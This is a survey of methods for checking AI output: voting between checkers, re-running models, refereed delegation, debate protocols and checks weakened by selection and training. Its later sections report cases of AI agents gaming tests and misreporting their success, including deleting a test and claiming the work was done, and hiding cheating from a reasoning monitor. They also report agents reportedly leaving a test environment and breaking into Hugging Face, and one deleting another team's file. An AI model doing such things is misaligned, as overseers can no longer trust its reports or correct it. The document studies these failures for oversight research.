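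Shi and colleagues tested whether a program could replace the reviews by choosing the more credible answer from their human groups and AI models. Disagreement showed where an error might be, but confidence was a poor guide to which side had made it. A perfect choice between the groups and Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried several rules for choosing between the two answers across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

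Some of the review time should go to answers on which the checks agree. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. About 23% of the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. A reviewer who starts with those claims finds more than twice as many shared errors as one who checks the same number at random.

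Logistic probes trained to recognise true claims ranked the mass-mean probes' shared errors better than a detector built to find those errors. A more accurate third checker may therefore be the best way to find mistakes that two weak checkers share. But ranking by confidence misses errors that both checkers make confidently, so a developer also needs to review a random sample of the answers they accept.

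## Settling a disagreement between two computations

A mismatch does not show which of the two results is wrong. If the results are invoice totals, a clerk can settle the disagreement by looking at both calculations. But repeating a computation that took a data centre a week would cost too much just to settle a dispute. Computer scientists have therefore devised ways to find the one step on which the two computations differ, and AI researchers have tried to extend the idea to arguments.

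### What running a model again can show

Re-execution can establish which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is true. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and a company can save money by quietly running a compressed version. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies offering the model Kimi K2, in which some scored only 61% to 72% for similarity to the reference version. A company can also alter a model's outputs by accident. A bug at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

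A validator can check an answer by regenerating only part of it. In a test from *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, a model took 32 seconds to write an answer of 792 tokens (words or parts of words). Given the earlier text, a validator with identical hardware and software regenerated the last 50 tokens in 2.6 seconds. Several validators can each check a few segments chosen at random. If someone has altered 2 of 20 segments and five validators each check three, the chance that at least one of them finds an altered segment is 81%.

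### Why identical models give different answers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. One common 16-bit format stores numbers near 65,504 only in steps of 32. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which the computer rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a sum of four products whose exact value is 0.002. One Nvidia chip returns 0.0020 and another returns 0.

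The order of the additions also depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines, who consider this the main reason that the same prompt gets different answers, whatever chip the server uses. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the highest-scoring token.

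When two tokens have nearly the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and all the later text depends on that token. If this happens at one token in a thousand on average, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of coming out unchanged. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on three types of Nvidia chip. The text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the task.

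Some differences have causes other than rounding. One of the models inserts the current date into its prompt, so tests that ran past midnight compared answers to different prompts. The date change alone made as many as 37.6% of problems appear to differ between chips.

### Comparing two runs despite rounding

One remedy is to fix the order of the additions. Cooper and colleagues did this for the layers that perform most of a model's arithmetic. The three chips then produced identical text for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and for all but one problem in the twelfth. An earlier remedy, which used more precise arithmetic, still left differences in up to 0.5% of problems. Cooper and colleagues' code ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as that remedy.

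Badash and colleagues instead wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates each chip's rounding. Its results matched the chips' exactly on 100,000 small matrix products, but the researchers have not yet used it to replay a whole model.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that runs will differ slightly and measure by how much:

1. The company and the verifier agree on a random seed, so both make the same "random" choices.
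2. The verifier passes the finished text through its own copy of the model. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
3. For each token, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen and how far that token outscored the one in the text. If they are the same, the difference is zero.
4. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with a tolerance set from honest runs.

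In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from different types of chip, the differences between those runs hid the smallest changes to one of the models, and the standard method failed to detect a slight increase in the randomness setting.

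If the company also sends a compact record of the model's internal activations, two tokens are enough to expose heavy compression. But this record shows only that the right model processed the text, so a dishonest company could have another model write the answer and then run the right model over it.

A short cryptographic proof gives a stronger guarantee that a computer ran a given program correctly. One system takes about 44 minutes to produce this proof for a single token from a model with seven billion parameters.

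### Finding the first wrong step

Suppose a client with only a laptop pays two companies to run the same program of a million steps, and their results differ. The client can't run the program on the laptop, and two differing results give no majority. Refereed delegation, a method from *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011), lets the client act as referee. Both companies started from the same state, meaning the complete contents of the computer's memory, and finished in different states, so there must be a first step after which their states differ.

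The referee finds this step by repeatedly halving the range. In each round, both companies send a fingerprint of their state at the midpoint. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the state in such a way that, in practice, nobody can find two states with the same code. If the fingerprints match, the referee searches the later half, and if they differ, the earlier half. Here is the search when one company goes wrong at step 700,001:

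| Round | State compared after step | Fingerprints | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Same | 625,001 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Same | 687,501 to 750,000 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | 700,000 | Same | 700,001 |

Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and a billion steps would need only 30. The referee then gets the small part of the agreed state that step 700,001 uses, runs that one step, and sees which company's result is correct.

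Inventing fingerprints doesn't help a dishonest company, because the honest company's fingerprints always describe the correct state. Any state on which the two agree must therefore be correct, and when the referee runs the next step from that state, the result will match the honest company's.

The client therefore gets the right answer as long as at least one company is honest, even if the client has hired five and the other four are colluding. A majority vote would fail in that case. "Honest" here means that the company ran the specified program without error, so the guarantee does not cover a mistake in the program. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that if every company is dishonest and their results differ, the referee will reject all but one and accept a wrong answer. If they all return the same wrong result, the referee has no dispute to settle. Companies can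 also fail together by accident, for example if they rent space in the same data centre.

Arun and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks, whose states can take up many gigabytes. Their referee first finds the disputed training step and then the disputed operation within it. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. To narrow the dispute, the companies have to repeat part of the training, about 5% if they save 20 states at each stage of the search.

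The method requires honest companies to get identical results, so Arun and colleagues fix the order of additions too. On one Nvidia chip, this nearly doubled the time an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took to answer. At least two companies must also do the whole job. Even so, Arun and colleagues estimate that the method takes less than ten times as much computation as a single ordinary run, compared with at least 10,000 times as much for a cryptographic proof.

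*TAO* (2025) searches for an operation on which the companies' results differ by more than a tolerance, so the results need not be identical. The referee then compares the disputed result with a mathematical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes, so the outcome may again depend on an honest majority.

Refereed delegation is already in commercial use, according to *Refereed Learning* (2025). Blockchain services such as Arbitrum and Optimism rely on the idea when they process transactions off the main chain and accept the results unless someone disputes them.

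### From computations to arguments

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar method for questions that can't be answered by running a program. Two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge who could not work out the answer alone. Each challenge narrows the dispute until it concerns a claim the judge can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One debater wrote the code, and the other says that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first debater defends the value by tracing the function line by line. The second disputes one line, which calls a software library, and the question becomes which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

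The 2018 proposal includes a theorem that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE by watching a debate between two perfect players. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Most experts believe it is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose answers the same judge could confirm from a short certificate alone. PSPACE includes, for example, whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. Listing every line of play would take far too long, but the debaters can play a single game, each making the best moves for their side, and the judge only has to see who wins.

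The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is right about the final claim. Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment in which a program identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, one of them arguing for the wrong digit, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

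In refereed delegation the program fixes the steps, but in a debate each debater divides up its own argument, so a dishonest one can choose parts that its opponent can't check. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. It divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these four claims is false, because 8,633 = 89 × 97, and the opponent can easily find the factor 89. If the number is instead the product of two 300-digit primes, a quick test shows both debaters that it is not prime, so both know that one of the four claims is false. But neither can find out which, because that would mean factoring the number.

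The opponent has to challenge one of the ranges, and loses if that range contains no factor. If the debater divides the chosen range into four at each of ten stages, an opponent who guesses will reach the false claim about once in a million debates. The dishonest debater therefore nearly always wins, although both sides know its argument is flawed.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered one solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). A debater must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent checks the steps and points to a false one, and the judge examines only that step. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the method rules out any argument too long to write out. For the software change, the author would have to explain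 how and why every part of the code works.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

The 2025 protocol keeps the argument short by giving the opponent an easier task. The opponent, now called the estimator, does not have to find the false claim but only to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The debater making the argument, called the prover, answers a yes/no question. The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
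2. The prover divides its argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They divide up that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

When the prover says that a probability is too high or too low, it gains the size of the error if it is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. At the last stage, human judgement determines the error. At earlier stages, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the one implied by its probabilities for the subclaims.

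In the earlier example of four ranges of possible factors, the estimator can determine that exactly one claim is false but not which one, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false claim either. If it picks a claim at random and challenges 75% as too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from obfuscation.

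A dishonest estimator could use the same freedom to cast doubt on a sound argument. Suppose all four subclaims are true, but the estimator gives each a 5% chance of being false. If the conclusion needs all four, the estimator can put the chance that it is false as high as 20%. If any three are enough, the estimator can claim at most 10%, because two subclaims would have to be false together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number ρ to measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. Here ρ is 4 when the conclusion needs every subclaim and 2 when any three are enough.

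The researchers prove two results for arguments with d levels of subclaims. The first is that an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, provided it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is no more sensitive than ρ. The other result limits what a dishonest prover can gain. For any prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

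where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computing. A prover trained to maximise its payoff therefore has a reason to answer correctly. The estimator needs more computing than the prover, by a factor that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. That part of the factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when the prover divides its argument into a few parts at a time.

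The protocol removes the average reward for obfuscation, but only by rejecting some true claims. If the only argument the prover can find is highly sensitive to its parts, the estimator can defeat it even when it is sound. Mathematical proofs are often this sensitive, because one false step can ruin a long proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

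The guarantee also concerns average payoffs over many questions, so the judge in a single debate may still be wrong. It does not correct human judges' systematic mistakes. The July 2026 version of the paper repairs the theorem, because an earlier version defined sensitivity in a way that did not support the main result.

### Experiments with people and models as judges

Experiments so far have tested simpler debates than these protocols describe. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

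Part of the gain from debate came from giving judges information they did not have. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the test to mathematics, programming, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than when they heard one model argue for a randomly chosen answer. But compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had read a text that the judges had not, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

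Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games in 2025. According to the summary of their results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method did worse as that system grew stronger.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate in a setup closer to how developers would use it in training. The judge sees a problem and one proposed answer, and its verdict is the reward for the model that proposed the answer. In the debate version, the judge also sees a critic's position or argument, which helped weak judges reward stronger models, as the title indicates.

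A judge may also do well after a debate because they already knew the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment that accounted for this by recording what the judges believed beforehand. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). Those percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the sample may have been small. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support for this.

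The weaker AI models that served as judges did not correct themselves in the same way. That is a reason for caution about experiments that use a model in place of a human judge, since a person might respond differently to the same debate.

### Mistakes that neither side disputes

A debate starts only if the two models disagree. Suppose both are wrong on 5% of a set of multiple-choice questions and, as on the Helm leaderboard, choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They would then agree on a wrong answer for 3% of all questions, and no debate would take place. On the other 2%, they would choose different wrong options, and the judge would hear a debate in which neither side is right.

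When two models give the same answer, a developer can force a debate by assigning one of them to argue against it. But that model may be unable to identify what is wrong with the answer. For example, if both models were trained on the same outdated tax rate, the one assigned to object may dispute the arithmetic, which is correct, and never mention the rate.

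## Systems trained or selected to pass a check

A test that catches 99% of a model's ordinary mistakes can become almost useless once a developer generates thousands of answers and keeps the ones that pass, because any mistakes left are ones the test can't detect. Training a model by rewarding it for passing has a similar effect.

### What share of accepted answers are correct

Let p be the share of candidate answers that are correct, and suppose that all of these pass the check. The false acceptance rate f is the share of wrong candidates that also pass. Out of N candidates, pN are correct and pass, while (1 − p)fN are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

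p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model writes 100,000 programs for a very hard problem. Only 0.1% of them are correct, and the test passes all of those and 1% of the wrong ones. Then 100 correct programs and 999 wrong ones pass, so only about 9% of the accepted programs are correct. On an easier problem, where half the programs were correct, 99% of those that passed the same test would be correct.

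Many systems let a model keep trying and then submit a program that passed. With the same p and f, the outcome depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Nothing passes | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 33.1% | 6.1% | 60.8% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

If a series of attempts counts as one answer, the false acceptance rate rises from 1% for one attempt to 65% for 100 attempts and almost 100% for 1,000. A developer who measured the rate on single attempts would not expect this.

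In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the general formula behind this table and shows that a weak check does little harm when there are few attempts. The success rate is lower than with a perfect check by at most the number of attempts times f. With five attempts and an f of 1%, the gap is at most five percentage points.

The problems that take the most attempts are usually the hardest, so a program that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry programming problems until they passed a small set of tests, then checked the passing programs with a much larger set. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers counted each accepted error as a loss, the best number of attempts was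 often below ten, even if computing cost nothing.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises as models improve. Both can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. Then about 17% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, and about 5% of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better choice, but the test misses four times as large a share of its errors. A false acceptance rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

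### What training does to a test

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct, 10 are wrong but pass the test, and 890 fail. The test passes 10 of the 900 wrong programs, so f is 1.1%. If training eliminates the failing programs and leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion, the model's accuracy rises from 10% to 91%. But every wrong program it still writes passes, so f is now 100% and the test no longer separates wrong programs from correct ones.

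Training can also make shortcuts more common, because a shortcut that works on many problems may earn rewards more often than any one genuine solution. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current coding models unseen problems in an environment where they could not access the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui suspects the models learned this in training environments that left answers accessible. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because the experiment tested models that had already been trained.

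Adding a second check to training can make cheating harder to detect. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while another model monitored its reasoning for signs of cheating. The monitor was useful until they also penalised the reasoning it flagged. The model then kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

Models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways, according to an August 2026 Anthropic study reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

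Cheating can spread between agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

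An informal test had a very different result. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed the cheat either. Mawer attributes the difference to the rules for accepting work rather than to exposure to bad code.

### Sakana AI's kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write and repeatedly revise kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as those of PyTorch, a standard software library, on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, but the company claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast, and its project page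 listed one speedup of 381 times.

The tasks came from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a benchmark that runs each kernel on random inputs and compares its output with PyTorch's. This independent recomputation works only if the two results stay separate, which Sakana's evaluation program did not ensure. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that some early kernels had reused results from an earlier PyTorch run, so the program was comparing PyTorch's answer with itself. Sakana discarded those results. After outsiders failed to confirm the published speedups, Sakana acknowledged that a memory flaw in the evaluation code had let other kernels avoid the correctness check, and apologised.

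Even a few such kernels can do great damage because the system selects the fastest kernel that passes. For example, 1,000 kernels might pass, of which 990 do the work and run up to twice as fast as PyTorch, while the other ten skip the work and appear to run 50 times as fast. The system would then always select one of those ten, even though only 1% of the accepted kernels are wrong.

The benchmark also lacked variety. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) described a revised system that achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. When the researchers removed the more than 80 tasks they considered faulty, the average fell to 1.49. On most of the faulty tasks, the PyTorch version did unnecessary work, so a kernel could easily beat it while giving the right output. On one task, the correct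 answer hardly depended on the input, and a kernel that used a fixed value ran 124 times as fast. The researchers used a language model to identify the wasteful PyTorch versions, so their corrected average depends partly on an AI check.

Sakana's new test varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in several ways. In that test, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage on input sizes the system had not optimised them for. Soon after the announcement, its chief executive, David Ha, had said the true gain would be closer to 10–100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

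Researchers still use Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels, but with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison in which the researchers started with the fastest kernel for each problem and rejected any that exploited the test until they found an acceptable one.

### How often agents cheat

The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Here are the rates for some of the 20 models:

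| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was using. An average cheating rate of 4% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in many of the 25 scenarios, or that it cheats every time in one of them. In the second case, running the agent again on that task would not help, because it would cheat again.

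These rates also don't measure what share of accepted work is false, which depends on how often the agent succeeds honestly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured both cheating and honest success on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate for 22 models was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts were honest solutions, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. An earlier government audit of records from the same benchmark found cheating in only 0.3% of them.

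Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, so an agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for checking that work.

Cheating seems rarer in everyday work, where fewer tasks are that hard. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

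All these figures depend on someone recognising the cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on human or AI judges by building known shortcuts into the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The count is reliable for those shortcuts but can't measure how often agents find others.

### Protecting the check

The simplest precaution is to tell the model not to cheat. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one set of instructions.

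Developers can also keep some tests out of training and hide them from the model. Suppose 90% of a model's programs pass the visible tests but only 70% also pass the hidden ones. If every correct program passes the hidden tests, at least 22% of the programs that passed the visible tests are wrong.

Hidden tests sometimes reject correct programs. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that in 25 of 98 tasks in one benchmark, a hidden test required a specific name or file location that the instructions neither stated nor implied. Units of code with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. If only a share t of correct answers pass, the share of accepted answers that are correct becomes pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). In the example at the start, setting t to one half would reduce that share from 9% to 5%.

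Hidden tests also become less informative with repeated use. A developer who tries 100 training methods and keeps the one with the best score on the hidden tests has selected for passing those tests, even if no model ever had access to them.

Another protection is to draw the test inputs only after the proposer submits its answer, as in Freivalds' test. But for most programs, random inputs can easily miss a rare error. If a program fails on one input in a million, a thousand random inputs will expose the error only 0.1% of the time. Fresh inputs also would not have helped with the kernel task that had a fixed answer.

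The proposer should also have no way to alter the checker or read the reference answer. The checker can run on a separate machine that receives only the finished output, which would have prevented Sakana's program from comparing PyTorch with itself. Separation is harder to maintain for agents that need tools and network access. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents left their controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Even perfect separation does not fix errors in the checker itself, such as the bugs found in Lean's kernels.

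### Adding a check of another kind

A second check can help a lot if it catches errors the first one misses. In the example with 100,000 programs, 999 wrong ones passed the first test. If a second test passes 1% of those and all the correct ones, about 10 wrong programs remain, and the share of passing programs that are correct rises from 9% to 91%. But if half of the 999 also pass the second test, that share rises only to 17%.

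Adding more checks of the same kind is often closer to the second case. Iyengar reports that at least six of eight AI judges wrongly accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems. A majority vote among judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

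For kernels, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* adds a check based on the hardware. It estimates the shortest time in which a chip could do the required work, and treats a kernel that seems to run faster as suspect. Errors in comparing outputs can't affect this check because it doesn't use them, but a wrong kernel that runs at a believable speed will pass.

Evaluators can also examine how an agent reached its answer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, built a tool that searches transcripts of past evaluations for cheating. People confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, warns that the tool may have missed others. As the OpenAI experiment showed, such a tool can also stop working if developers use its findings to train the agent.

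### When a weak check is worth having

A weak check is most useful when the system producing the answers is already reliable and gets only a few attempts. If 90% of answers are correct and the check passes all of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, about 95% of the accepted answers are correct.

When correct answers are rare, the decision depends on what each kind of result is worth. Let B be the benefit of a correct answer and L the loss from a wrong one that someone relies on. Using the accepted answers pays, on average, if

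p·B > (1 − p)·f·L.

If p is 0.1% and f is 1%, a correct answer has to do about ten times as much good as a wrong one does harm. That may be true of an idea for a new material, which a laboratory will test anyway, but probably not of code that controls a power station.

A weak check can also save work for a stronger one. In the example with 100,000 programs, an expert who reviewed only those that passed would read 1,099 and still find all 100 correct ones. Lange and colleagues used AI reviewers this way in their revised kernel system. The reviewers were right only 73% to 82% of the time in tests, depending on the type of error. But for one class of operations, filtering out the kernels they rejected raised the proportion of valid kernels among those reaching the hardware tests from 55–70% to 80–85%. The hardware tests could then catch many of the errors the reviewers had missed.

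## Checking work that no person can redo

Sakana's AI reviewers could be wrong about one time in five because hardware tests came after them. Some of the most advanced AI work has no such test to follow, and no person could repeat it. Mathematics is an exception, since a proof assistant can check an argument that nobody has read. Elsewhere, a separate route can usually obtain only part of the result:

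| Work | What a separate route can obtain | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a cipher | A forged signature or secret key, which anyone can test | Which other ciphers the method threatens |
| Designing a protein | A laboratory measurement of whether it binds its target | Whether it would work as a medicine |
| Forecasting | The outcome, once the date arrives | Every forecast whose date is still to come |
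| Declaring a model safe | The results of particular tests | How the model behaves outside those tests |

### Attacks on encryption

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

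A company can prove that it has a practical attack on a digital signature scheme without revealing how the attack works. An outsider creates a new pair of keys, hands over only the public one, and asks for a signature that should require the private one. A computer can check the signature in a fraction of a second.

But some real weaknesses can't be demonstrated because the attack would take too long. An attack reduced from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ is about 270 million times as fast, but still too slow for anyone to run. Outsiders would have to try it on much smaller keys or study the mathematics. The weaknesses the companies describe may be of this kind, since the companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public.

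For now, the public has to rely on people who have seen the details. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calling the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. His confirmation counts as a second check only if British experts tested the result themselves. The two companies' findings would also support each other if both had found the same weakness, but it is unclear from their statement whether they did.

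Anthropic published a different set of results in November, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One result is an attack that needs much less additional computation as the key gets larger than experts had expected. It requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has, so outsiders can only check the mathematics and estimate how much computation the attack would take. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers concludes that breaking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack does not break lattice cryptography.

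Both assessments concern the attack as published, and CIRG expects improvements to it soon. CIRG encourages developers to combine ciphers based on different mathematics, so that a single discovery is less likely to break the whole system.

### Proteins that a laboratory can test

An expert often can't tell from a protein's design whether it will bind to its target, but a laboratory can make the protein and test it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes such a test. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to make. The laboratory found binding in 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). At least one design bound to each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, though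 the two figures come from separate experiments.

An 11% success rate would be useless for invoices, but here a failed design wastes little more than its test. Easier tasks had higher success rates. When the model rewrote the binding parts of six existing small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound.

Anthropic sent designs for 16 targets to two contract laboratories. Neither laboratory could get a usable measurement for one target, which clumped together under the test conditions, so Anthropic excluded the 120 designs for it. Of the remaining 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. But none of the 90 designs for one target, a protein with an unusually smooth surface, bound to it. A success rate measured on some targets is therefore a poor guide to the next one.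 Anthropic reported the outcome of every design it delivered, including those from failed campaigns. This matters because a company that published only its successful campaigns could make almost any method look good.

### Finding contradictions without knowing the answer

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, but that can take years. A single outcome also proves little, since an event with a 30% chance often happens. It takes around a hundred resolved forecasts to tell whether events happen 70% or 60% of the time.

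Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for errors without waiting for the outcome. They ask a system several questions whose correct answers must obey a known rule. For example, a team's chance of reaching the final of a tournament cannot be lower than its chance of winning the tournament. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

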